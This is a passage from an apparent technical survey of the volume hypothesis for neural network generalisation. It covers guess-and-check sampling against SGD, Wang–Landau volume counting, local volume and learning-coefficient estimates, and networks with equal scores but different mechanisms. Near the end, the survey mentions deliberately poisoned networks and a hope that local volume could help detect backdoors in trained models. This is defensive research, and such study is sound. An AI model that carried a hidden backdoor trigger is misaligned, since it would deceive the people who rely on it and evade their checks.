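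Because the answer depended on the correction, Peleg and Hein based their main conclusions on average test accuracy, which needs no correction. Wider networks generalised better under SGD, but width made almost no difference under guess and check and didn't change the probability that a random network fits the data. Deeper networks generalised worse under guess and check, and either worse or no better under SGD. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture, at least on training sets of up to 32 images. They don't claim that depth is harmful in general.

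Two further checks suggest that the loss alone does not explain SGD's advantage. When SGD started from networks that guess and check had found, it improved their test accuracy in almost every case and ended up with networks much like those it produced from ordinary starts. When SGD made only one pass through the data, its normalised losses were similar to those of guess and check, but its networks were still more accurate at the same normalised loss.

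With 16 training digits, guess and check got 17.2% of new images wrong and SGD got 3.7% wrong, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips. This result is consistent with the modest form of the hypothesis but not the bold form. Mingard and colleagues had found much closer agreement between SGD and the posterior, but they used 10,000 training images.

### What the theorems assume

Buzaglo and colleagues proved that guess and check generalises if a narrow "teacher" network gives all the right answers and each weight can take only a few values. They also bound the share of bad solutions. Let p again be the probability that a random network computes the right function. Among the parameter settings that fit N examples, the share with an error of ε or more is at most

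2 exp(−(εN − ln(1/p)) / 6)

The bound can fail, with probability at most this same number. If p = e^−1000 and ε is 10%, the bound is uninformative at N = 10,000, but at N = 20,000 it puts the share below 10^−72. A training method that generalised badly on such a task would have to be very strongly biased towards a tiny part of the space.

The theorem's guarantee is too weak to be useful with 16 images. Even if half of all random networks computed exactly the right function and we accepted a one-in-five risk of failure, it would only guarantee an error below about 48% for a single draw. Guess and check did far better than that in the experiment. The theorem also does not limit how much better SGD's solution might be than a typical one.

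The guarantee weakens as the sampled network gets wider. In the earlier example with a teacher of 10 hidden units and a sampled network of 1,000, about 28,000 examples were enough for an error below 10%. With 10,000 hidden units the same formula gives about 153,000, because the output weights of all the extra units have to be zero. Buzaglo and colleagues reduce the number of examples needed in deeper networks by giving each unit its own scale factor, so that one zero switches off the whole unit. They also prove a version for continuous weights in networks with one hidden layer, assuming that the training inputs are at least a minimum angle away from the teacher's boundaries. For Gaussian inputs the angle they measured was near the computer's rounding error, so this version did not give a better bound.

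In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) study guess and check in matrix factorisation, a standard model in which the network is a product of weight matrices, with or without a nonlinear function between them. The learner has to recover an unknown low-rank matrix from a limited number of measurements. They prove that guess and check gets worse as the weight matrices get wider, until it is no better than chance. Making the network deeper instead improves it until it is nearly perfect. The width result is, as far as they know, the first canonical case in which guess and check is provably inferior to gradient descent.

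A small linear example shows why width and depth can have opposite effects. Suppose all four entries of an unknown 2×2 matrix are 1, and we know three of them. If the matrix has rank one, its rows are multiples of each other, so the fourth entry must be 1.

If U and V each have k columns of independent Gaussian numbers, each of the four entries of UVᵀ is a sum of k random terms. As k grows, the entries, once rescaled, approach four independent Gaussians. Guess and check keeps the draws in which the three known entries are close to 1, but in this limit the fourth entry is independent of them, so its value is as random as if there had been no data.

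A product of many random 2 × 2 matrices, by contrast, is almost always close to rank one, because repeated multiplication stretches one direction more than the other and the difference compounds. A draw that matches the three known entries will then usually have a fourth entry close to 1. This bias toward low rank gives the right answer only because the unknown matrix itself has low rank.

Matrix factorisation is very different from image classification, but the result rules out a theorem that random solutions generalise as well as trained ones in every wide network. It also fits the no-free-lunch argument, since under a prior with independent entries, the three known numbers don't help predict the fourth.

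### Counting networks with a random walk

Guess and check cannot fit more than a few dozen examples, and more classes make it harder. With ten classes, random guesses get all of 30 examples right about once in 10^30 attempts. Physicists have a similar problem when they count the arrangements of a material's particles that have a given energy, because arrangements with some energies are too rare for random sampling to find. In 2001 Wang and Landau published an algorithm for this problem.

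It's easiest to see how it works with ten coins. There are 252 ways to get five heads but only one way to get ten. If we keep turning over a randomly chosen coin, we spend about a quarter of the time at five heads and about a thousandth at ten. Suppose we already knew the number of ways g for each number of heads, and accepted each proposed move with probability

min(1, g(current) / g(proposed))

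At nine heads, the chance of picking the one remaining tail is 1/10, and we always accept that move because g falls from 10 to 1. At ten heads, every pick leads to nine heads, but we accept only 1/10 of these moves because g rises from 1 to 10. Moves in the two directions are therefore equally frequent when the walk spends equal time at nine and ten heads. The same holds for every other pair of neighboring levels, so the walk visits rare levels as often as common ones.

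We don't know g at the start, so the algorithm estimates it as it runs. It begins with g = 1 for every level and multiplies the estimate for the current level by a factor f at each step, which makes the walk less likely to return to that level. Once the walk has visited all levels about equally often, the algorithm clears the visit counts, replaces f by its square root and continues with smaller corrections. When f is very close to 1, the estimates are proportional to the true values.

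For a neural network, the parameters take the place of the coins, and each level is a combination of training and test accuracy. The result shows how much of parameter space belongs to each combination. To find the accuracy of a typical solution, we take the networks with no training errors and find the test accuracy with the largest volume. Physicists call the logarithm of such a volume an entropy.

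Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, used this method on a small fully connected network that had to separate the points of a spiral. Among the networks with no training errors, those with very high test accuracy occupied the largest volume, and this accuracy increased with depth.

In *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues extended the approach to several classification and regression tasks and to networks with up to a million parameters. They treat each parameter as a particle moving along a line, and combine the Wang–Landau method with a simulation of the particles' motion. At low training loss, the networks that fill the most volume of parameter space generally did better on test data than those found by SGD and similar methods. They call this the high-entropy advantage. It was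 larger in narrow networks, and in one of their examples it disappeared once the network was wide enough.

This goes further than the bold form of the volume hypothesis, because random solutions here are better than trained ones. It also seems to contradict the experiments with 16 to 32 images, in which SGD did much better.

### From 30 to 600 examples

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, propose that both results are right and differ because of the amount of data. They used the Wang–Landau method on training sets of intermediate size, with 30, 300 and 600 images from ten classes of digits (MNIST) or clothing (Fashion-MNIST).

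The networks have binary weights, each either +1 or −1, so there are finitely many networks and "volume" is a count of them. The base network has one convolutional layer, two fully connected layers and 75,958 weights. A deeper version has one more convolutional layer, and a wider version has twice as many hidden units. Each step of the walk proposed flipping between three and nine weights, and the program then tested the new network on every training and test image. Several walkers covered overlapping ranges of test accuracy in parallel and sometimes swapped networks. The longest run took 645 hours.

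With 30 training digits, the typical base network that fits the data has a test accuracy of 28.5%, compared with 58.7% for gradient descent. With 600 digits, the figures are 75.0% and 88.5%. The table shows by how many percentage points training beats random sampling, for gradient descent on the full training set (GD) and for SGD on small batches.

| Images, network | GD, 30 | GD, 300 | GD, 600 | SGD, 30 | SGD, 300 | SGD, 600 |
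|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 | 27.4 | 11.7 | 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 | 16.7 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 | 27.1 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 | 24.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 | 17.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 | 25.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 |

From 30 to 300 images, the lead shrinks in all twelve comparisons, usually by a wide margin. From 300 to 600, it shrinks in eight and grows in four. On MNIST, the lead with the deeper network grows from 8.3 to 12.6 points for GD and from 6.5 to 7.1 for SGD. On Fashion-MNIST, the lead for SGD grows from 7.3 to 8.4 points with the base network and from 6.1 to 6.8 with the deeper one. All four increases may be noise, because the largest, 4.3 points, is about as big as the spread between training runs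 of that network, and the other three are well within the spread. Some of the decreases may be noise too.

Whether training loses its advantage with more data depends on how we measure it. Guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy. With 30 digits, the base network under GD improves on this by 48.7 points, and a typical random solution achieves 38% of that improvement. With 600 digits, the random solution achieves 83% of GD's improvement, so the prior accounts for more of the gain over chance. But the random solution makes 1.7 times as many errors as GD with 30 digits and 2.2 times as many with 600. This ratio rises from 30 to 600 images for all three networks on MNIST but falls on Fashion-MNIST.

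Pakman and colleagues also found that with more data, the volume concentrates more sharply around its most common test accuracy. Solutions that fit 600 images are much more alike in accuracy than solutions that fit 30, as expected from the theorem of Buzaglo and colleagues, in which bad solutions become exponentially rare as the training set grows. But the volume also falls off quickly toward higher accuracy, so networks as good as the trained ones are unusual among those that fit. The walk covered only about ten percentage points around the peak and usually didn't reach the trained networks, so we can't use it to estimate how rare they are.

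The proposed reconciliation is plausible, but these experiments don't establish it. Training still does better in every cell at 600 images, and nobody has shown random solutions catching up in the same networks. Yang and colleagues also used continuous weights and different tasks, so the amount of data isn't the only difference between their work and these experiments.

Binary weights also affect training, because a weight that can only be +1 or −1 can't move a small step along a gradient. Pakman and colleagues therefore trained with BinaryConnect, which updates a continuous copy of each weight and uses only its sign in the network. GD on the full training set beat SGD on small batches in 16 of the 18 settings. They say that their networks differ from typical ones with continuous weights, and that they chose binary weights to make it possible to estimate the volumes.

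The experiments also disagree about what width and depth do to random solutions.

| Work | Task | Wider | Deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peleg and Hein | two classes of images, up to 32 examples | almost no change | worse |
| Alexander and colleagues | recovering a low-rank matrix | worse, down to chance | better, up to nearly perfect |
| Zhang | separating a spiral | not reported | better |
| Pakman and colleagues | ten classes of images, 30 to 600 examples | better in five of six cases | better in three, worse in three |

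There may be no general rule, because width and depth change the prior over functions, and whether a change in the prior helps depends on the task.

That dependence also leads to an objection to the hypothesis itself. Whether a solution generalises well depends on the test data as well as on the network and the training set, so Pakman and colleagues argue that, as a basic explanation, "good solutions fill most of the volume" is either a tautology or ill-defined. They prefer to start from simplicity bias, which one can define without mentioning the test data, and to treat the large volume of good solutions as its consequence on tasks with simple answers. This seems right, although it brings back the question of why real tasks suit the bias.

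### Equal accuracy, different networks

Test accuracy is a coarse way to compare a random solution with a trained one. *The Grokked Illusion*, a follow-up to the high-entropy work, compares networks that do modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders). A network groks when it fits its training data long before it generalises. According to an earlier study, *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, this delay happens because gradient methods settle too quickly into a poor solution, much as a liquid that cools too fast becomes a glass instead of a crystal.

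*The Grokked Illusion* (2026) took networks that had already learned the task and trained them to memorise new, noisy data. Networks sampled from the high-volume region kept about 95% accuracy on the original test, while networks trained with AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent, fell to about 75%. The sampled networks' weight matrices also had a higher effective rank before and after this training. So two procedures can produce networks that do equally well on a test but differ in how easily later training damages them.

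The route to a solution can differ even when the final function is the same. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studies a task on which SGD looks much like random search. The input is a list of n numbers, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them, which the learner has to identify. With n = 50 and k = 3 there are 19,600 possible triples, and a guess that gets two of the three numbers right predicts the label no better than chance. During training, accuracy usually stays near 50% for a long time and then jumps to 100%, as if SGD had found the answer by luck.

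Barak and colleagues give several reasons to reject the idea that SGD works by random search. Searching through random parameters should take time exponential in n, because a random network is almost never close to the right function. On small problems, the number of steps SGD took grew only as a power of n, with an exponent roughly proportional to k.

A search that guessed triples at random could avoid the exponential running time, but about 1% of its runs would succeed by luck within the first 1% of the average time, or some 10,000 runs in a million. Barak and colleagues saw no such early successes in a million runs of SGD. They also found that the time to succeed depended mostly on the initial parameters, and much less on which examples SGD drew. Making the network wider eventually stopped speeding up learning, whereas it should keep helping if every extra unit were another random guess.

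What SGD does instead is visible in the gradient. Take five inputs, let the label be x₁x₂, and start a single ReLU unit with all five weights equal to 1. Use the loss −yŷ, where y is the label and ŷ the output. The gradient for weight i, averaged over all 32 inputs, is then

−E[y xᵢ 1(x₁ + … + x₅ ≥ 0)]

For i = 1, the product y xᵢ is x₁x₂x₁, which equals x₂ because x₁² = 1. A single input is fairly strongly correlated with whether the sum is positive, and the gradient is −3/16. For i = 3, the product is x₁x₂x₃, which has a weaker correlation of the opposite sign, and the gradient is +1/16. The first step of gradient descent therefore raises the weights on the two inputs that matter and lowers the weights on the other three, even though a single unit like this can't compute the label.

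Barak and colleagues call the difference between these correlations a Fourier gap. It shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−(k−1)/2) as n grows, so it takes on the order of n^(k−1) examples to tell it apart from noise. They prove that SGD can learn the task this way in a network with one hidden layer, given particular starting weights and very large batches. For the wider range of networks in their experiments, they rely on measurements. The largest change in any weight since the start of training grows steadily while the accuracy is still flat. This growth, the "hidden progress" of the title, does not occur in the same way when the labels are pure noise.

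A program that tried triples at random until one always predicted the label would end at the same function as every successful run of SGD, so we could not tell the two methods apart by their final functions alone. Similarly, even if P_OPT(f|S) and P_B(f|S) were equal for every function f, that would not show that SGD finds those functions by anything like random draws.

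## The volume around one trained network, 2019 to 2026

The Wang–Landau experiments estimated the total volume of all networks with a given accuracy. Other experiments start from one trained network and estimate the volume of the parameter space around it in which networks behave in nearly the same way. Pakman and colleagues distinguish this local volume from the volume in their own hypothesis, which covers all solutions that do well on new inputs, anywhere in parameter space.

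### Walking out of a basin

Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, asked why SGD avoids solutions that fit the training data but fail on new data. To produce such solutions, they "poisoned" networks by training them to classify the training images correctly and a second set of images wrongly. On photographs of house numbers, an ordinary network and a poisoned one both classified every training image correctly, but the ordinary network had a test accuracy of 97.1% and the poisoned one 28.2%.

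They then measured the basin around each network. They chose a random direction in parameter space, moved away from the trained parameters until the training loss passed 0.1, and recorded the distance r. For a network with n parameters, the volume is

V = ωₙ × (average of rⁿ over all directions)

where ωₙ is the volume of an n-dimensional ball of radius one. With 3,000 directions per network, the basins of good solutions came out at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than those of bad ones.

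Because n is so large, a small difference in radius is enough to produce a ratio like this. In a network with 270,000 parameters, a radius 9% larger gives a volume about 10^10,000 times as large. Errors grow in the same way, so overestimating the radius by 1% would add more than 1,100 orders of magnitude to the volume.

The volume also depends on how the weights are scaled, because rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can change the distances between weight settings without changing the function. Huang and colleagues corrected for the scale of the weights but left open how "volume" should be defined.

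### Why random directions miss most of the volume

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, made the definition more precise. A point belongs to the region only if the whole straight line from the trained parameters to that point stays below the cutoff. They also mostly replaced the loss with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs of the trained and altered networks, averaged over a set of inputs. This measures how much the network's behaviour changes, without using the correct answers. If the trained network gives two possible next words 50% each and the altered network gives them 57% and 43%, the divergence is about 0.01 nats.

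The region's ordinary volume can be infinite. In one collection of handwritten digits, some pixels are always blank, so the weights attached to them can take any value without leaving the region. Scherlis and Belrose therefore define local volume as the probability that weights drawn from the network's Gaussian initialization distribution fall inside the region.

They also found that the original estimator gives values that are far too small. Suppose the region is an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions, with a half-width of 1 along 500 axes and 100 along the other 500. Its volume is 100^500, or 10^1000, times that of the unit ball. A line from the center in a random direction has a component along every axis, so it soon leaves the region through one of the narrow sides, typically at a distance of about 1.41. From such distances, the estimator gives a ratio of only about 10^150.

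The formula is still correct as an average over all directions, but nearly all of that average comes from rare directions that line up with the long axes. A few thousand samples will almost certainly miss them. *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the same problem, noting that at a fixed distance only a small set of directions may keep the loss low.

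The remedy, called preconditioning, is to sample long directions more often and correct for the resulting bias. Scherlis and Belrose multiply each random direction u by a matrix P with determinant one to get v = Pu. They measure the radius r along v and divide rⁿ by the length of v to the power n. In the example, P would stretch the 500 long axes and shrink the short ones by a factor of 10, and every sample would then give exactly 10^1000.

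For a real network, nobody knows the long axes in advance. Scherlis and Belrose look for them using the running average of each parameter's squared gradient that the optimiser Adam keeps, since small values suggest flat directions. They were surprised that this worked much better than using the full matrix of second derivatives in a test on a network with 4,810 parameters. One possible reason is that the flattest directions close to the trained parameters are not the ones that extend furthest.

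Researchers can compare preconditioners without knowing the true volume, because the estimator almost never gives a value that is much too large. The chance that it overestimates by m orders of magnitude is at most one in 10^m, so the larger of two estimates is almost certainly more accurate. Researchers still don't know how far the best estimates fall below the true volume.

### One in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸)

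Pythia is a family of language models whose developers released copies saved throughout training. For the version with 31 million parameters, Scherlis and Belrose estimate that random initial weights would land within 0.01 nats of the trained network with a probability of about

1 / 10^(3.6 × 10⁸)

or one in a 1 followed by 360 million zeros. They tested behaviour on 20 passages of text, with about 11,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in all.

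The estimated volume grew roughly as the cutoff to the power n/2, so raising the cutoff from 0.01 to 0.1 nats would increase the probability by about 15 million orders of magnitude.

The probability estimated from the local volume also covers only one region of parameter space. Reordering a layer's hidden units leaves the function unchanged, and a layer of 1,024 units has about 10^2,640 orderings. P(f) includes all of these copies and any unrelated solutions elsewhere in parameter space, while the local volume includes only points that can be reached in a straight line from the trained weights.

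A codeword for an event this improbable would be about 1.2 billion bits long, or nearly 40 bits per parameter. A single-precision number takes only 32 bits, so listing the weights would be shorter. Either the estimate is far below the true volume, or training has moved many weights to values that are very rare under the initial distribution, or both.

A probability this small doesn't make the trained network a surprising outcome. Any particular sequence of 1.2 billion coin flips is about as improbable, yet flipping a coin that many times always produces some sequence. To judge whether volume makes this network more likely than others that fit the data equally well, we have to compare the volume of its region with the volumes of theirs.

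### Comparing good and bad networks

Scherlis and Belrose compared the local volumes of two image networks with the same 3.4-million-parameter architecture, one trained normally on CIFAR10 and the other trained with poisoning. The poisoned network had the smaller local volume, with or without preconditioning. This was true even when they measured behaviour only on clean training images, where the two networks behave indistinguishably.

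For much of the training run, the poisoned network had the larger volume. Its volume fell below the other network's only after about 30,000 steps, when it began to overfit. Until then, poisoning had mainly slowed its learning. Local volume generally falls as a network learns, so a large volume can mean that a network has learned little. For Pythia 31M, local volume fell rapidly at first and then more smoothly.

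Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) found in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* that networks that generalize well can have small volumes after training too. They used the original estimator with 500 directions and varied the amount of correctly labelled data. A network trained on 60 digits had a test accuracy of about 67.5%, and one trained on all 60,000 had 97.7%. Both fit the 60 digits, but the network trained on all 60,000 had a much smaller basin when measured by the loss on those 60 alone.

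Training on 60 digits never finds the better solution, which has a smaller basin than the poor one. This fits the idea that training tends to find large basins, but contradicts the idea that networks in larger basins generalise better. Adding data shrinks the poor solution's basin faster than the good solution's, until the good solution's basin is relatively large.

Poisoned networks had smaller basins in these experiments too, with a minor exception for lightly poisoned networks on CIFAR10. When Fan and colleagues kept the data fixed and varied the batch size, larger basins went with higher test accuracy. But in modular arithmetic, training for 5,000 passes instead of 500 barely changed the training loss, while basin volume shrank steadily and test accuracy rose greatly. Fan and colleagues conclude that volume alone can't reliably predict generalisation.

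On modular arithmetic and a spiral-shaped classification task, training sometimes found a network that didn't have the largest basin. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small basins of the same kind may have a large total volume. This is possible, but measuring one basin at a time can't confirm it.

### Two volume hypotheses

Scherlis and Belrose distinguish the strong volume hypothesis, that training samples from the Bayesian posterior, from weaker versions. They think the strong version is probably false for real networks, because gradient descent in a bowl-shaped basin converges exponentially faster along steep directions. If one direction is 100 times as curved as another, then by the time the spread of runs along the shallow direction has halved, the spread along the steep one has shrunk by a factor of 2^100. Under a posterior, the two spreads would differ only by a factor of 10. Noise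 that is equally strong in every direction would eventually correct this, but batch noise tends to be stronger in steep directions.

Under the basin volume hypothesis, the chance of ending in one basin rather than another is proportional to their prior volumes. The hypothesis drops the claim about what happens inside a basin. If a basin means every parameter setting that flows to the same low-loss region, the hypothesis is nearly true by definition for gradient descent without noise, because a run ends in the region exactly when it starts in the basin. But the estimator measures only the neighbourhood of similar behaviour, which may be a tiny part of that basin.

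They also give a version that one could test. Let A and B be two regions with low training loss. Then

ln[P(A)/P(B)] = ln[volume of A / volume of B] + ln[density in A / density in B]

P is the probability that training ends in a region, and each volume is a region's share of the initial distribution. The density is the average factor by which training has multiplied the probability of points in the region. Before training, the density is 1 everywhere, so the density term is zero. The hypothesis is that the volume term is still larger than the density term at the end of training.

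The two-weight unit is a counterexample, because +−+ and +−− have equal volumes and the density term explains all of the difference between them after training. For large networks, the experiments give volumes but not densities. Scherlis and Belrose call their results "broadly consistent" with the volume hypothesis and propose measuring the set of starting points that leads to each final behaviour.

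### The local learning coefficient

A related measure describes how fast the volume shrinks as the cutoff gets stricter. It comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. Let V(ε) be the volume near a trained network where the loss is within ε of its minimum. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (ln 1/ε)^(m−1)

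where c is a constant and m is a whole number that matters much less than λ. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, or LLC.

With two parameters and an excess loss of w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. If the excess loss is w₁² alone, w₂ is free and the region is a strip of width 2√ε, so λ = 1/2. Each direction in which the loss rises as w² adds 1/2 to λ, each direction in which it rises as w⁴ adds 1/4, and a free direction adds nothing. A higher λ therefore means the data constrain more of the parameters.

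The LLC doesn't determine the volume. An excess loss of 100w₁² + 100w₂² also gives λ = 1, but its disc has a hundredth of the area. But λ avoids the problem of units, because smooth changes of coordinates don't change it, as *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains.

To estimate λ, researchers run noisy gradient descent from the trained parameters, with a quadratic penalty for moving away from them. At temperature T, each curved direction raises the average loss by about T/2, however sharply it curves. The estimate is the total rise divided by T, so each curved direction adds about 1/2 to it.

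In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They also rounded the weights to fewer and fewer possible values until the loss rose by 0.5. Models with higher estimated LLCs needed finer rounding, and the relationship was nearly linear over large parts of training (R² of about 0.98). This is a useful check, but some correlation was likely anyway because both quantities mostly rise during training. Urdshals and colleagues warn that the LLC estimates are sensitive to the sampler's settings and probably differ from the true values.

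### Constraints without a circuit diagram

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, compared this kind of measurement with a mechanism they had identified independently. They studied how the one-billion-parameter Pythia model predicts closing brackets in nested strings. They assigned roles to 26 of its 144 components by removing components and altering their signals. These roles include tracking which brackets are open and identifying which type must close next.

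They then estimated an LLC for each component in the final model. Removing components with higher values tended to have a larger effect, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On bracket contexts from natural text, where they had not identified the mechanism, the correlation was only 0.16.

They also followed the components through 154 saved copies of the model. Changes in a component's total curvature correlated with changes in the effect of removing it (median 0.51). But the median was still 0.50 when they replaced each component's removal effect with the typical component's, so most of the correlation reflects a trend across the whole model. A count of constrained directions, which is closer to the LLC, was more specific to each component but barely correlated with the growing importance of the 26 components in the mechanism (0.09). Ji and colleagues explain that these components grew stronger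 along directions that were already constrained.

With standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its usual size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer exploring the neighbourhood of the trained model. When the spring pulling the weights back towards their trained values was strong enough to prevent this, the estimate depended only on the spring.

Even a perfect estimate of λ or of local volume would be a single number for a region of parameter space. It would measure how tightly the network's behaviour constrains its weights, but would not show which component tracks the open brackets. Ji and colleagues identified that component through their interventions, and they say that geometry alone cannot identify the computation behind a change.

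Scherlis and Belrose hope that local volume will eventually help to detect backdoors (hidden responses to a secret trigger) and other unwanted behaviour. Their poisoned network gives this some support, because its volume was smaller even on images where it behaved normally. An unusually small volume might be a reason to inspect a network, but someone would still have to find out what the network had learned.

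## One function, several mechanisms, 2020 to 2026

Mingard and colleagues counted two networks as the same outcome if they assigned the same labels to the test inputs, so their comparison of SGD with Bayesian sampling could not detect any difference in mechanism between such networks.

A network with two hidden units is enough to show what the labels can hide. Suppose the inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and the right answer is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Both of these formulas give the right answer:

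- A: ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- B: ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Formula A compares the inputs, while formula B counts the ones and corrects the count when it reaches two. Deleting the second hidden unit makes A wrong on (0,1) and B wrong on (1,1).

Testing on more inputs would separate these two, since at (½, ½) A gives 0 and B gives 1. But no input can separate two networks that compute the same function in different ways. For example, to output x₁ + x₂, one network can add the inputs first and pass the sum through its hidden units, while another passes each input through separate hidden units and adds at the end.

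In symbols, the probability of a function f is a sum over the mechanisms m that compute it:

P_B(f|S) = Σₘ P_B(f, m|S)

P_OPT(f|S) = Σₘ P_OPT(f, m|S)

The experiments compare the total posterior probability of f with the total probability that SGD reaches f. These totals could be equal even if nine-tenths of the posterior for f came from networks like A and nine-tenths of the SGD runs that reach f ended at networks like B.

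### Why the infinite-width posterior has no learned features

Most of the comparisons also used the Gaussian process for infinitely wide networks, which is limited because its kernel, or table of covariances, depends on the architecture and the images but not on the labels. The kernel is the same whether we sort the same digits into odd and even or into small and large, and only the way the formula combines the training labels changes.

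A real network may change how similar it treats two images as being during training. If it learns to detect closed loops because they help to tell an 8 from a 3, it will treat images with loops as more alike than before. Researchers call such changes feature learning, and a fixed kernel cannot represent them.

Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, show why the features stay fixed in this limit. They study networks with one hidden layer of N units, trained with Langevin noise so that the weights follow a Bayesian posterior. To make the posterior tractable, they let each unit respond to the average behaviour of the others. If the network's output is scaled by 1/√N, a unit with incoming weights w and outgoing weight a has a probability given by

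−ln p(w, a) = prior terms + a²Σ(w) / (2κ²N) − a R(w) / (κ²√N)

up to a constant. Σ(w) is the unit's average squared activation on the training data, κ sets the strength of the noise, and R(w) measures how well the unit's activation matches the part of the target that the rest of the network has not yet explained.

As N grows, both terms that involve data shrink to zero, so each unit keeps the distribution it had before training. The network can still fit the data because each unit's average contribution shifts by order 1/√N, the output scaling multiplies that shift by another 1/√N, and the N shifts add up to a change of order one.

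Agreement between SGD and this Gaussian process therefore suggests that we can predict the most common labellings without considering learned features. The trained networks, which had 1,024 units per layer, may still have learned features, and the agreement can't explain any that they did learn.

### Bayesian theories with learned features

The limitation comes from the fixed kernel, not from Bayesian sampling as such. Göring and colleagues' theory predicts that features appear abruptly at finite width. The group trained networks with 512 hidden units to multiply a few of their many ±1 inputs, a task of the kind Barak and colleagues studied. The network's output has no correlation with the target until the number of training examples passes a critical value, when the correlation jumps. The infinite-width theory predicts a smooth rise instead.

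The simple version of the theory underestimates how quickly the error falls after the jump, because it treats all units alike. In real networks, units that start slightly better aligned with the target receive larger updates. As these units reduce the error, they leave less for the others to correct. With 100 training examples, hardly any units had specialised, but with 1,000, a few units were strongly aligned with the target while most remained close to their starting state. When Göring and colleagues added an adjustable prior variance for each input, the theory matched the measured errors.

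This theory predicts that a few of a network's hidden units will specialise and that their weights will concentrate on the relevant inputs. It can't predict which units, because renumbering the hidden units leaves the posterior unchanged, so each is equally likely to specialise.

Papagiannouli, Trevisan and Zito (2026), in *Beyond NNGP*, show that features can change even in the infinite-width limit if the weight on the training loss grows in proportion to the width. The posterior then concentrates on the kernel κ that minimises

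I(κ) + ½ yᵀ(κ_D + 1)⁻¹y

Here I(κ) is a penalty that is larger for kernels that are rarer among random networks, y is the list of training targets, κ_D is the kernel restricted to the training inputs, and 1 is the identity matrix. With a single training example whose target is 2, the second term is 2/(κ + 1), which falls from 1 to 0.5 as κ rises from 1 to 3. The first term is at its minimum at the usual fixed kernel, so a small move away from that kernel barely raises the term and can improve the fit. The best kernel therefore differs from the fixed one unless all the targets are zero.

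A kernel is still a coarse description of a mechanism. It shows which inputs a layer represents as similar, but not the operations that make them so, and different arrangements of hidden units can produce the same kernel. Papagiannouli and colleagues tested their predictions only on networks with one hidden layer.

Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, come closer to a distribution over mechanisms. They study an attention layer, the part of a language model that lets each position in a text take in information from other positions. A table of weights, the attention pattern, sets how much each position takes from each of the others. The task is to output the previous token at every position, so the correct pattern puts the weight on the position one step back.

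They average over all the network's weights to get a posterior over attention patterns. They assume the pattern is a mixture of looking everywhere equally and looking one step back, which leaves two numbers to find. With softmax attention, the usual kind, in which the attention weights are positive and add up to one, the most probable pattern changes abruptly at about 300 training sequences. With linear attention, a simplified kind, the network first learns to look everywhere equally and then shifts gradually towards copying. The predicted transitions appeared in both Bayesian sampling and ordinary training with Adam.

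Here a Bayesian posterior predicts a working part of the network and how much data that part needs to appear. But the task was designed to have one correct pattern, and the calculation allows only two ingredients. The calculation does not cover the harder case where several mechanisms solve the same task and separate runs end up with different ones.

### Equal scores, unequal generalisation

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) tested how much the seed matters for a language task. They took BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of text, and trained 100 separate copies to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the initial weights of a small output layer and the order of the examples.

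All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on sentences like those in training. On average, two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the 9,815 test examples, so a typical pair differed on about 680. If we define a function by the labels it gives to all the test examples, the 100 runs almost certainly produced 100 different functions.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on sentences for which shortcuts give the wrong answer. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that looks only at which words the sentences share will predict that it does. Accuracy on examples of this kind ranged from 0% to 66.2% across seeds, with a mean of 19%. On examples with a misleading prepositional phrase, it ranged from 4% to 76%. Random guessing would score 50%. Accuracy on misleading passive sentences varied little across seeds, with no model getting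 more than 4% right.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) is one later attempt to connect these results to the models' internals. It describes the better models as using syntactic features and the worse ones as using something like a bag of words, which ignores word order. It also cites work that found the two groups in separate basins of the loss landscape.

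This makes it plausible that the networks' mechanisms differ, but McCoy and colleagues measured only outputs. Their experiment shows that networks with equal test scores can compute different functions. To show that one function can have different mechanisms, we need networks that agree on every possible input and whose internal workings someone has analyzed.

### Two ways to add on a clock

Modular addition, or addition with remainders, is one such case. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to compute a + b modulo 59. There are only 59² = 3,481 possible pairs, so every pair can be tested, and two networks that answer all of them correctly compute the same function.

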